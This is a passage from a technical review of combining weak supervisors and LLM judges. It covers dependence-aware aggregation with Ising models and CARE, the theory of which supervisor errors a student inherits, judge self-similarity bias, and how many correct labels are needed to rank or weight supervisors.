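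The 22-point shortfall on MNLI is probably larger than it would be on clearer questions. Kohli sampled equally from items with low, medium and high human disagreement, and at least 80% of the human annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. On many of the others, a large minority of people also gave an answer that was counted as wrong. Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, since the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 clearer items and 1.99 on RewardBench, where the correct answers don't come from a human vote.

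A panel with few effective votes can still be more accurate than its best member. In *SynthAVE*, the panel with 2.6 effective votes was more accurate than any of its judges. The formula describes how much an equal-weight average benefits from having several judges, and doesn't account for how accurate each judge is.

### Finding the links between supervisors

A developer who knew that B and C were copies could count them as one vote. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) tries to discover such links from the votes. Its method predicts each source's votes from the others' votes, treating the correct label as unknown. It adds a link between two sources only if the link improves the prediction by more than a fixed penalty.

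The penalty does more than save computation. Suppose we add a fourth supervisor, D, which is right 70% of the time and independent of the rest. If B and C were perfect, we would estimate that A is right on 56% of items and D on 54%, and their agreement product would be about 0.01. The actual product is 0.24, so we can now tell from the votes that the supervisors don't all make mistakes independently. But the votes fit equally well whether B and C are copies, or B and C are perfect while A and D share mistakes.

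A fifth independent supervisor, E, breaks the tie. The false explanation now requires A, D and E all to share mistakes with each other, while the true one still requires a single link. A method that prefers fewer links will choose correctly here, but it can choose wrongly when there are many copies and few independent supervisors.

Bach and colleagues prove that their method finds the true links if it has enough data and several conditions hold, including that enough sources are better than chance. On real tasks such as extracting facts from medical abstracts, learning the links improved F1 by 1.5 points on average.

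### Ising models for judges

*Ising models*, which physicists developed to describe magnets, give every pair of judges a *coupling*. A positive coupling makes the two more likely to vote "yes" together. Balasubramanian and colleagues, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, fit separate couplings for positive and negative items and derive the best way to combine the votes. With Jᵢ = 1 for a "yes" from judge i and 0 for a "no", the log-odds that the item is positive are

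b + Σ aᵢJᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼJᵢJⱼ

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges, and cᵢⱼ is the pair's coupling on positive items minus its coupling on negative ones.

If the couplings are the same for both classes, every cᵢⱼ is 0 and the best rule remains a weighted vote. The dependence still affects the weights. In the example with copies, B and C would have a combined weight of 0.41 instead of 0.41 each.

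If the couplings differ between the classes, weighting the votes is generally not enough. Suppose two toxicity judges both react to swear words and so wrongly flag the same harmless comments, but respond to different things in toxic comments. When both vote "yes", the evidence for toxicity is weaker than the sum of their votes suggests, so the pair needs a negative cᵢⱼ.

A rule that ignores dependence between judges can be wrong with high confidence. In an example with three judges, two of which tend to agree, an item with one particular pattern of votes has a 3.8% chance of being positive. A rule that uses each judge's true error rates but assumes independence puts the chance at 96.8%. The effect on overall accuracy is much smaller, because this pattern occurs on only about one item in 400. The published probabilities imply that the best rule is right on 86.2% of all items and the rule that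 assumes independence on 83.8%.

Two theorems show that adding judges doesn't always close such gaps. In the first, every judge votes "yes" on half of the positive items and half of the negative ones, so a single vote gives no information about an item's class. But the judges tend to vote as a block, in either direction, on positive items and to split on negative ones. The best rule therefore labels an item positive when the vote is lopsided, and its error rate falls to zero as the number of judges grows. A rule that assumes independence gets no information from the votes, so it always picks the more common class.

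In the second theorem, every judge is better than chance on both classes. On positive items the judges again move as a block, usually toward "yes" but sometimes toward "no". Whenever the block moves toward "no", the independent rule is wrong, however many judges there are. If half the items are positive and the block is wrong on 20% of those, the rule's error rate settles at 10% as judges are added. The best rule avoids these errors by treating a very lopsided vote, even for "no", as evidence of a positive item.

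Both theorems compare the independent rule with one that already knows how the judges behave. They also rely on a particular kind of dependence, and it isn't obvious that real judges vote "no" nearly unanimously mainly when the answer is "yes". The experiments are therefore more informative about practice. Six language models judged whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is factually correct. Each method learned from unlabelled votes, and these are the accuracies on test items, averaged over 20 trials:

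| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

The full model beat the independent weighted vote by seven or eight points on every task. The simpler version, which is still a weighted vote, beat it by three to six points, so weights that allow for dependence can work much better than weights that don't.

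A developer without labels may see smaller gains. Balasubramanian and colleagues say they tuned the settings by hand "for best performance", which suggests they used correct labels to choose them. They also don't report how the best single judge did, so we can't tell whether the Ising models would have passed the test that Kohli's panel mostly failed.

### Separating quality from shared biases

Couplings describe links between pairs of judges, but one bias can affect a whole panel. If every judge gives higher scores to longer answers, length acts as a *confounder*, a hidden factor other than quality that influences all the scores. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of the item's quality and one or more confounders.

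CARE starts from a table of how strongly each pair of judges remains related after accounting for all the other judges. It splits the table into a part with few nonzero entries, which captures direct links between particular judges, and a part that a few hidden factors can explain. One version, CARE-SVD, treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and weights the judges by how strongly they respond to it.

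The other version, CARE-Tensor, uses the direct links to sort the judges into three groups whose errors should be independent once quality and the confounder are fixed. It then examines how all three groups' scores vary together, much as Zhang, Chen and colleagues do for crowd workers. This gives the typical scores for each combination of quality and confounder, which CARE-Tensor uses with Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an item is good.

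Zhao and colleagues tested the method with 11 to 20 small language models as judges. On all six datasets with numerical scores, CARE-SVD had the lowest error. The largest improvement, 26.8%, is relative to majority vote on a dataset where the plain average did much better than majority vote. Compared with the average, the error fell by 9% there. The other six datasets involved yes-or-no labels or choices between two texts:

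| Dataset | Majority vote | Average score | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

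CARE-Tensor beat majority vote and the plain average on all six datasets. Dawid–Skene fell below majority vote on three of them, by about 15 points on the two PKU datasets. CARE-SVD also fell below majority vote on those three. The choice between the two versions of CARE therefore matters, and a developer would have to make it without seeing these results.

The hidden confounders sometimes had a plausible meaning. On a set of peer reviews, one had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. On the PKU safety data, however, the confounder's correlation with length was only 0.12, so it isn't clear what it represented.

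CARE can separate two hidden factors, but it must also identify which one is quality. By default, it assumes that quality causes the strongest shared variation in the scores. If length influences the judges more than quality does, CARE will mistake length for quality and reward it. When this is a risk, Zhao and colleagues suggest either checking the factors against a small set of human ratings or choosing a factor that affects all the judges about equally. The second option doesn't help with a bias that all the judges share to a similar degree.

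### How much can a better rule recover?

Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as the simpler ones, but tested neither CARE nor an Ising model. The limit does hold when all the judges are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation. Nothing then distinguishes one judge from another, so no weighted vote can improve on equal weights. Kohli's MNLI panel was fairly close to this case, since the judges had similar accuracies and it hardly mattered whether two came from the same family.

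The gains from Ising models and CARE are therefore compatible with the small gains in Kohli's experiments. Dependence-aware methods can help when the panel is uneven, for example because some judges repeat each other or share errors only on one class, but they can't add the independent votes that the panel lacks.

Even on uneven panels, the correction can lower accuracy. Berti-Equille tested a rule that divides each agent's vote by the number of agents built on the same base model. On the 160 MMLU questions, it raised accuracy from 62.4% to 71.6%, because it stopped the six weak Llama agents from dominating the vote. On a set of 10,000 questions, the gain was about three points. But when Berti-Equille added ten slightly altered copies of the best agent, majority vote's accuracy rose to 80.8%, while the rule's stayed between 71% and 72%.

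The same pattern appeared in hundreds of smaller groups drawn from the 13 agents. On MMLU, discounting beat majority vote in 98% of random groups whose largest family was not the most accurate, but lost in 84% of those whose largest family was. Berti-Equille then tried to tell the two cases apart without correct labels, using two statistics, including how often the largest family agrees with the other agents. Across all four benchmarks, both did about as well as guessing.

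Berti-Equille also tested CARE-SVD and a simplified Ising model on the MMLU questions. CARE-SVD scored 58.0% and the Ising model 62.0%, no better than majority vote. This is weak evidence against either method. The published Ising model handles only two classes, so the test used a substitute, and CARE had to treat each answer option as a separate yes-or-no item. With that setup, CARE also did slightly worse than majority vote on simulated independent agents, which suggests that the setup partly caused its low MMLU score.

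### Errors that every supervisor shares

All of these methods identify supervisors whose votes don't fit a common pattern. If every supervisor makes the same mistake, the methods can't detect it, because the mistake is the common pattern.

Suppose each supervisor independently picks the longer of two answers 90% of the time and the shorter one otherwise. The longer answer is better 70% of the time, so each supervisor is right 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66). But the agreement product for every pair is 0.64, so the agreement method estimates that each is right 90% of the time. The votes have the same distribution as those of independent supervisors who are 90% accurate, but the hidden label behind them is which answer is longer.

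No check on the votes can reveal the problem. An Ising model would find no unusual links between pairs, and CARE would find a single hidden factor and identify it as quality. Adding more supervisors of the same kind increases confidence in the combined label but can't raise its accuracy above 70%. A student may learn the length rule more easily than the real task, since length is simple to recognize.

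Counting effective votes wouldn't warn the developer either, because the formula uses correlations between errors, and finding the errors requires correct labels. Kohli's nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of them. A developer who saw only the votes couldn't tell which 29 were wrong.

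## Is the most accurate supervisor the best one to learn from?

In Li and Cai's example from the first section, the student dropped the errors it couldn't represent. A less accurate supervisor can therefore produce the better student if most of its errors are ones the student can't represent.

Take two supervisors that estimate the value of houses relative to the average house. The correct label is 2 for a large house and −2 for a small one. Half the houses of each size have fresh paint, which makes no difference to their value. Supervisor A exaggerates the effect of size and answers 3 or −3. Supervisor B judges size correctly but adds 2 for fresh paint and subtracts 2 for old paint. The student's features record a house's size but not its paint:

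| House | Correct label | A's label | B's label | Student of A | Student of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, fresh paint | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Large, old paint | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Small, fresh paint | −2 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| Small, old paint | −2 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

B's student can't distinguish fresh paint from old, so the best it can do is predict the average of B's labels for each size. Those averages happen to be exactly right. A's student can use size, so it copies A's exaggeration in full.

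### Inherited and filtered errors

Li and Cai work this out for any number of supervisors. They assume that labels are numbers, that squared error measures accuracy, and that all the supervisors share one *linear learner*. With such a learner, training on a weighted average of labels gives the same predictions as training one student per supervisor and averaging the students with the same weights. A least-squares fit on frozen features has this property, as long as the training settings don't depend on the labels. The results don't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a neural network, which lacks this property.

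In the simplest case, the student finds the closest fit to its labels that its features allow, called a *projection*. Each supervisor's error then splits into a part that the student can represent, and so inherits, and a remainder that it filters out. The average product of the two parts is 0, so their average squares add up to the supervisor's average squared error. In the example, the student inherits all of A's error of 1 and filters out all of B's error of 4.

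If the weights sum to 1, the student's average squared error is

R(w) = A + Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ Γᵢⱼ

Here A is the error the student would have even with correct labels, because its features can't express the right answer perfectly. The weight of supervisor i is wᵢ, and Γᵢⱼ is the average product of the inherited errors of supervisors i and j, so Γᵢᵢ is supervisor i's average squared inherited error. The filtered errors don't appear in the formula.

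The combined label contains both kinds of error, while the student replaces the filtered part with A. The student therefore beats the combined label it trained on only if the filtered error is larger than A.

Suppose location also raises or lowers a house's correct value by 1, independently of size and paint. Both supervisors get this right, but the student has no information about location, so A = 1. Supervisor A's student now has an error of 2, worse than its supervisor's 1. Supervisor B's student has an error of 1, compared with its supervisor's 4.

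Many linear students also use regularization, which pulls their predictions toward 0. This adds a term to the formula, because a supervisor's errors can cancel some of the pull. In an extreme case, the correct label is 1 for every item and the student predicts half of whatever label it is trained on. A perfect supervisor then produces a student that always predicts 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25, while a supervisor that always answers 2 produces a student that always predicts 1, the correct label.

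### When the best labels make a poor student

A developer who knew the supervisors' errors might choose the weights that make the combined label as accurate as possible. If the errors are uncorrelated, these weights are inversely proportional to each supervisor's squared error. In the first version of the house example, they are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The combined label then has an error of 0.8, lower than either supervisor's. But the student inherits an error of 0.64, whereas it would have inherited none if B had been given all the weight.

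Li and Cai show that this mistake can be arbitrarily large when we measure it as a ratio. Consider two supervisors with uncorrelated errors:

| | Inherited error | Filtered error | Weight for the best combined label | Weight for the best student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Supervisor 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The first set of weights almost discards supervisor 1 because its labels are so inaccurate. The student then inherits an error of about 0.98, which is about 99 times the 0.0099 it inherits with the second set. If we change 0.01 to 0.001 and 100 to 1,000, the ratio rises to about 999, and it can be made arbitrarily large. More data wouldn't help, because the developer has already found the exact weights that minimize the wrong error.

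The ratio makes the harm look larger than it is. It compares *excess risk*, the error above A, and it grows mainly because the best possible excess risk shrinks toward 0. If the weights are positive and sum to 1, the student's excess risk can't exceed what it would get from the worst single supervisor, which is 1 in both examples. If A were 5, the student's total error would be 5.98 with the first set of weights and 5.01 with the second, a difference of about 19%.

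Knowing how the supervisors' errors correlate isn't enough to predict the student's error, either. If the student can represent some kinds of error and not others, its error can be anywhere from A to A plus the error of the combined label, even with the same accuracies and correlations. The previous section's methods for finding supervisors that make the same mistakes can identify which votes are redundant in a combined label, but not which supervisors are redundant for a student.

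Return to the houses, and imagine a supervisor that overstates the effects of size and paint by 1 each, so that its squared error is 2. We can add one of two others:

- The first judges size correctly but overstates paint by 2. Its errors have a correlation of 0.71 with the original supervisor's, and giving it any weight makes the combined label worse. Yet a student trained on its labels alone has no error.
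- The second overstates size by 1 and understates paint by 1. Its errors are uncorrelated with the original supervisor's, and averaging the two halves the error of the combined label. But both exaggerate size equally, so the student gains nothing.

### Two worlds with the same data

All of this assumes we know the errors, which requires correct labels. Li and Cai prove with a small example that, without those labels, even unlimited unlabelled data can't in general reveal the best weights for the student.

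Every item has three features, u, z and v, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The student can use u and z but not v. The supervisors' labels are

supervisor 1: 2u + z + v

supervisor 2: −2u + z − v

The correct label is ½u + v in the first world and −½u − v in the second. The items and the supervisors' labels are the same in both worlds, so any student trained on those labels is the same too.

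If supervisor 1 has weight t and supervisor 2 has weight 1 − t, the student learns to predict (4t − 2)u + z. The weights can change only the number in front of u, which should be ½ in the first world and −½ in the second. Solving 4t − 2 = ½ gives t = 5/8, and solving 4t − 2 = −½ gives t = 3/8. These are the average squared errors:

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
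| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Student with weights 5/8 and 3/8 | 2 | 3 |
| Student with weights 3/8 and 5/8 | 3 | 2 |
| Student with equal weights | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Student with correct labels | 1 | 1 |

A method that uses only unlabelled data must choose its weights the same way in both worlds, so it can't be right in both. For a given t, the student's error exceeds the best possible value by (4t − 2.5)² in the first world and (4t − 1.5)² in the second. The average of the two is never below 0.25, so every method has an excess error of at least 0.25 in one of the worlds, even if it chooses the weights at random. Equal weights give an excess of exactly 0.25 in both, which makes them the safest choice here.

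The developer also can't tell whether training a student is worthwhile. Supervisor 1's student is worse than supervisor 1 in the first world (4.25 against 3.25) and better in the second (8.25 against 11.25).

In this example, the more accurate supervisor does deserve more weight, but the data don't reveal which one it is. The correct labels in the second world are those in the first with the signs reversed. Agreement methods have a similar ambiguity, because the votes fit two opposite sets of accuracies. Those methods usually assume that most supervisors are better than chance, which doesn't help here because in each world one supervisor's labels correlate positively with the correct labels and the other's correlate negatively.

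The problem goes beyond reversed signs. If we add any pattern to the correct labels and subtract it from every supervisor's error, the supervisors' labels don't change. We can therefore learn from disagreements how the supervisors' errors differ, but not what error they share. We can't treat this shared error as a constant and ignore it when comparing weights, because it can change which weights are best.

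A more capable student wouldn't remove the ambiguity. If we drop v from the correct labels, so that they are ½u and −½u, the student can represent them perfectly. The student will then do at least as well as its combined label. But the best weights are still 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and the reverse in the other.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Knowing exactly how the supervisors were trained can help. If each supervisor is a least-squares fit to correct labels on its own known features, we can recover from its labels the part of the correct label that those features capture. Only the part that no supervisor can represent remains unknown.

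The students can still depend on this unknown part, because their features differ from the supervisors'. We can find the best weights without correct labels only if the students trained on different supervisors all depend on it in the same way, because it then changes all their errors by the same amount. To know whether each student is more accurate than the labels it was trained on, we need the stronger condition that no student depends on the unknown part.

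In another of Li and Cai's examples, this fails even though the supervisors are perfectly trained. The correct label is u + v + 2z in one world and u + v − 2z in the other. Supervisor 1 has only the feature u, so its best prediction is u. Supervisor 2 has only v, so it predicts v. The student has a single feature, u − v + 2z. It learns to predict one sixth of this feature from supervisor 1's labels and the negative of that from supervisor 2's, so its prediction includes +z/3 in the first case and −z/3 in the second.

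So supervisor 1's student has the right sign for z in the first world and supervisor 2's student has it in the second, although neither supervisor's labels contain any information about z. In each world, the better student has an error of 4.83 and the other has an error of 7.5. Knowing the supervisors' accuracy wouldn't help the developer choose between the students, because both supervisors have an error of 5 in both worlds.

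A different assumption works more like the agreement methods. Write supervisor j's label as aⱼ times the correct label plus an error, and assume that this error is uncorrelated with the predictions of students trained on the *other* supervisors. The average product of supervisor j's label and student k's prediction is then

aⱼ × (average product of the correct label and student k's prediction)

We can compute the left side from unlabelled data. If we divide the result for supervisor j by the result for supervisor l, using the same student k, the unknown average product cancels and leaves aⱼ/aₗ. With at least three supervisors, this gives all the ratios, provided the students' predictions are somewhat correlated with the correct labels. Only the overall scale remains unknown, because doubling the correct labels and halving every a would leave the supervisors' labels unchanged. We can estimate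 the scale from a modest number of correct labels.

Errors that are uncorrelated in the supervisors' labels can become correlated in the students' predictions, so the usual assumption that supervisors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the correct label isn't enough. This can happen when a student's features record only the sum of two unrelated patterns, because the student then can't distinguish the patterns.

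Developers can't verify either set of assumptions with unlabelled data. The first set also requires more knowledge than they usually have about a language model, because its labels don't come from applying a known formula to the correct labels.

Li and Cai more cautiously assume only that the correct labels lie within some distance of a reference, such as the supervisors' average. This gives a range for how much a student improves on its labels. If the whole range is above 0, training the student is sure to help. In the two-worlds example, a distance just large enough to allow both worlds gives a range of −1 to 3 for supervisor 1, so the student could be better or worse than its labels. The distance has to come from outside knowledge.

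### Accuracy as a guide in practice

In RAVEN's image experiments, Jeon and colleagues found that more accurate supervisors generally produced more accurate students. This is consistent with the theory if every supervisor passes on about the same share of its error, because the most accurate one then passes on the least error. Similar shares are plausible for supervisors that differ only in their random seeds.

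Li and Cai simulated 2,000 groups of ten supervisors whose errors had no particular relation to the student's features, so the inherited share varied little. The rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70. In another 2,000 groups, where the inherited share varied widely, the correlation was 0.34. All the experiments in their paper are synthetic, so they don't show how often accuracy is a poor guide to value in practice.

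RAVEN's student is close to the one in the theory, since it is a linear classifier on frozen features, but it trains with cross-entropy instead of squared error, so the formulas don't apply directly. Jeon and colleagues' comparison with the most accurate supervisor also doesn't settle the question, because their oracle picked the supervisor with the best labels, and a different one may have produced the best student.

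The house example suggests a further concern about RAVEN's weights. If we give supervisor A weight w and supervisor B weight 1 − w, and train the student and the weights together to minimize squared error, the remaining loss is 4(1 − w)². It is lowest when A has all the weight, because the student can fit A's labels perfectly. But for the same reason, the student learns all of A's error, which makes A the worse supervisor. Training the weights this way penalizes errors the student can't fit, even though those errors would have done no harm.

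### Complementary knowledge

The experiments with language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* point to another property that matters besides accuracy. As the first section described, students improved less when their errors were more similar to their supervisor's. The researchers measure similarity by comparing how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

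similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To find the observed agreement, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give each answer, add up the products and average over the questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models that are as accurate as these. For example, if two models give the correct answer average probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 on questions with four options, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3/3 = 0.58. If the observed agreement is 0.79, the similarity is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.5. A developer without correct labels can measure the observed agreement but not the chance agreement.

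The study used four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students with 7 to 9 billion. These are the average accuracies across all pairs and tasks:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also learned what only the supervisor knows | 89.2% |

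The researchers then looked at the test items where the supervisor and the student trained on correct labels gave different results. When only the supervisor was wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it had not inherited most of those errors. When only the supervisor was right, this student was right 42.2% of the time. The researchers attribute these successes to knowledge gained from the supervisor, but some may have another cause, because a second student trained on correct labels would probably also get some of those items right.

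In Li and Cai's formula for a projection student, correct labels are always at least as good as weak ones, so a supervisor's extra knowledge can't raise the ceiling. The higher ceiling in the table depends on something the formula leaves out. Similarity compares the supervisor with the student before training, whereas inherited error depends on what the student can learn. For example, a student may not exaggerate the effect of size at first but could easily learn to.

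The evidence for complementarity is also only correlational. After controlling for the difference in accuracy, the correlation of −0.35 corresponds to about 12% of the remaining variation in how much students improved. The researchers note that to show a causal effect, one would have to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do well.

Similarity also affects how models judge answers. In the same study, nine language models judged whether other models' answers were correct, without seeing reference answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama-3.1-70B was the more accurate of the two on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A judge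 that resembles the student is therefore likely to overlook some of the mistakes that training should correct.

### When every label is correct

Even when all the labels are correct, the strongest model doesn't always provide the best training data. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, had nine language models write worked answers to mathematics problems. They kept only the problems that all nine had solved and trained student models of three sizes on each model's answers. More accurate models did not consistently produce more accurate students. Wrong training answers can't explain the differences between students, since every model had solved every problem, but the answers did differ in their wording and reasoning steps.

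Hu and colleagues also propose a way to choose between correct answers. They estimate how much each answer would require the student to change, based partly on how low a probability the student assigns to the text. They train the student on an answer picked at random from those with the lowest estimates, and update the estimates as the student learns. When 30 models supplied candidate answers to the mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 60.3% across six tests, compared with 56.8% for the best alternative method.

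This is ordinary distillation from capable models, not weak-to-strong training. Like RAVEN, the method favors training data that suit the current student. This is safe in Hu and colleagues' work on mathematics because they first remove the wrong answers. Otherwise, the answers easiest for the student to learn would include some that repeat its own mistakes.

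## How much do a few correct labels help?

Telling which supervisor deserves more weight generally takes some correct labels, not just unlabelled data. A few dozen labels are enough when the supervisors differ a lot in accuracy, but separating similar ones can take more than a thousand.

### Ranking two supervisors

The simplest way to compare two supervisors is to score both on the same labelled items. Only the items that exactly one of them gets right help show which is better. If their errors are independent and their accuracies are 90% and 70%, only the better one is right on 27% of items (0.9 × 0.3), and only the worse one on 7% (0.1 × 0.7). With accuracies of 75% and 70%, the shares are 22.5% and 17.5%, so a small sample can easily favor the wrong one.

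Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of labels that a paired test needs. With independent errors, it is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is how often the test finds a difference between two equally accurate supervisors. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is how often it detects a real difference of the given size. The squared sum is about 7.85, so the two cases need

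90% and 70%: 7.85 × 0.30 / 0.04 ≈ 59 labels

75% and 70%: 7.85 × 0.3975 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,248 labels

The second gap is a quarter as large as the first, which alone multiplies the number of labels by 16.

Fewer labels are needed when judges share mistakes, because shared mistakes cancel out in the comparison. At an error correlation of 0.39, the average among the nine judges on MNLI, the second case needs about 760 labels. Correlated errors therefore make it easier to find the panel's best member, although they also make the panel's vote less informative.

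With two classes, the developer can save more labels by labelling only the items on which the supervisors disagree, since when they agree, both are right or both are wrong. This takes about 20 labels in the first case and 500 in the second.

Ranking many supervisors takes more labels than comparing two. Ten supervisors form 45 pairs, and dividing the 5% error rate among those pairs roughly doubles the number of labels needed for each. Kotawala found that even MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, was too small to separate four of the nine neighboring pairs of models in its top ten by this standard.

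A developer who has to choose one supervisor doesn't need a statistically significant result. If two supervisors have true accuracies of 75% and 70%, picking the one that scores higher on 100 labels finds the better supervisor about 79% of the time. On average, this method loses only about one percentage point of accuracy compared with always picking the better one.

### Fitting the weights

*Stacking* takes every supervisor's predictions on the labelled items and finds the weights that bring the combined predictions closest to the correct labels. Unlike accuracy-weighted voting, which scores each supervisor separately and hardly changed the vote in the nine-judge study, stacking also accounts for overlap between supervisors. Several copies of one supervisor therefore end up sharing the weight of one.

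*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) combines the scores of several LLM judges into one, using a learned function rather than a weighted sum. The training ratings come from language models that imitate human raters, so the quality of the imitation limits how well the function can predict human ratings.

The weights can also differ from item to item, as *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) proposes. Over ten tests, this raised the average rank correlation by 0.079 compared with equal weights. It beat the strongest single judge in 12 of 16 tests, and its average gain over all 16 was 0.039. But the best way to combine judges depended on the task and the judges, so a developer may need correct labels just to choose a method.

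Correct labels can also make weak judges worth keeping. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared a full panel with its five most accurate judges on RewardBench2, after calibrating both on labelled data. The average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer), where lower is better, was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the five judges. In Weaver, by contrast, removing bad verifiers was one of the most useful steps. The difference makes sense because labels can reveal how a bad judge errs, and a fitted combination can then correct for it.

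If the goal is a good student, the labels should score the students and not the supervisors. In the house example, supervisor A's student predicts 3 for a large house and supervisor B's student predicts 2. Let w be A's weight. One correct label of 2 for a large house gives the equation

3w + 2(1 − w) = 2

so w = 0. Stacking the students gives B all the weight, whereas ranking the supervisors by accuracy would have picked A. For the linear learners that Li and Cai study, mixing the students this way is equivalent to mixing the labels before training.

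### How many labels the weights need

In the two-worlds example from the previous section, only one number is missing, the average product of the correct label and the feature u. It is ½ in the first world and −½ in the second.

In the first world, each labelled item gives a product of 1.5 or −0.5, with equal probability. If the developer averages n of these products and uses the average to set the weights, the student's expected excess error is 1/n. With four labels this is 0.25, the same as with equal weights, and with 100 labels it is 0.01.

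Li and Cai prove a general version of this result. The expected excess error from choosing the weights is at most

v × d / n

Here v is an upper limit on the average squared size of the correct label for any item, and d is the number of *unresolved directions*. These are the independent ways of shifting weight that change the student's predictions when the developer doesn't know whether the change helps. With m supervisors, d is at most m − 1 because the weights must sum to 1. In the two-worlds example, v is 2.25 and d is 1, so the bound is 2.25/n. The true value is less than half of that.

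With ten supervisors and v = 1, the bound is 0.09 for 100 labels and 0.01 for 900. The formula doesn't include the number of features the student uses, so a larger student doesn't make the weights harder to choose. Knowing how the supervisors were trained can reduce d.

Li and Cai also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, although their lower bound is at least 85 times smaller than their upper bound. In their simulations, each unresolved direction added about the label noise divided by n to the excess error. The total was 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65 times that amount with 2, 4 and 8 unresolved directions.

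Finding a single best supervisor is easier than finding the best mixture. When Li and Cai increased the number of supervisors from 2 to 512, the same measure rose from 0.50 to 7.11 if the best weighting put all the weight on one supervisor, and from 1 to 511 if it spread the weight over all of them.

### When the labels alone are enough

A developer with correct labels could also ignore the supervisors and train the student directly on the labels. Weak supervisors are worth using when there are few labels compared with what the student has to learn, and when some mixture of the supervisors is close to correct.

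Suppose that a student has 100 equally important features and that always predicting 0 gives a squared error of 1. The labels contain noise with a variance of 0.25, and the best mixture of five supervisors would leave a squared error of 0.05. Li and Cai's formulas, which assume normally distributed features, then give these expected errors:

| Correct labels | Five supervisors, weights fitted to the labels | Labels alone, lower limit for any method |
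|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.130 | 0.556 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.333 |
| 200 | 0.056 | 0.111 |
| 500 | 0.052 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.024 |

The middle column can't fall below 0.05, because the labels serve only to choose between mixtures. Training on the labels alone has no such limit, so it can do better at about 450 labels, or sooner if only a few features mattered much. Methods that also use the labels to correct the student's remaining mistakes wouldn't have the 0.05 limit either, but the formulas don't cover them.

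The crossover point varies widely in practice. In the BoxWRENCH study, Zhang and colleagues compared training on correct labels alone with training on weak labels first. On four of six older benchmarks, training on correct labels alone took fewer than 200 labels to catch up. On two of the study's more realistic tasks it took more than 1,000, and on a third it still hadn't caught up after using all the available labels.

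Past the crossover, weak labels can make the student worse. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) used a medical image model to label tissue samples. It measured the students by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. With 20 correct labels, adding weak labels raised the AUC from 0.662 to 0.851. From 100 correct labels onward, every amount of weak labels lowered it. With 5,000 correct labels, adding 50,000 weak ones lowered it from 0.970 to 0.874. On chest X-rays with 15 possible findings, the crossover came between 250 and 500 correct labels.

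In evaluation, by contrast, a developer can use the labels to correct for the judge's bias. The judge scores every item, and the labelled items show how far its scores are off on average. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) estimates that if a judge's squared correlation with human ratings is 0.4, using its scores improves precision about as much as having 1.5 times as many human labels. For example, 200 labels with the judge give about the same precision as 300 without it.

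### Rare cases

A random sample can miss the cases that matter most. If a group makes up 1% of the data, 100 random labels have a 37% chance of including none of it. For a group that makes up 0.1%, the chance is 90%.

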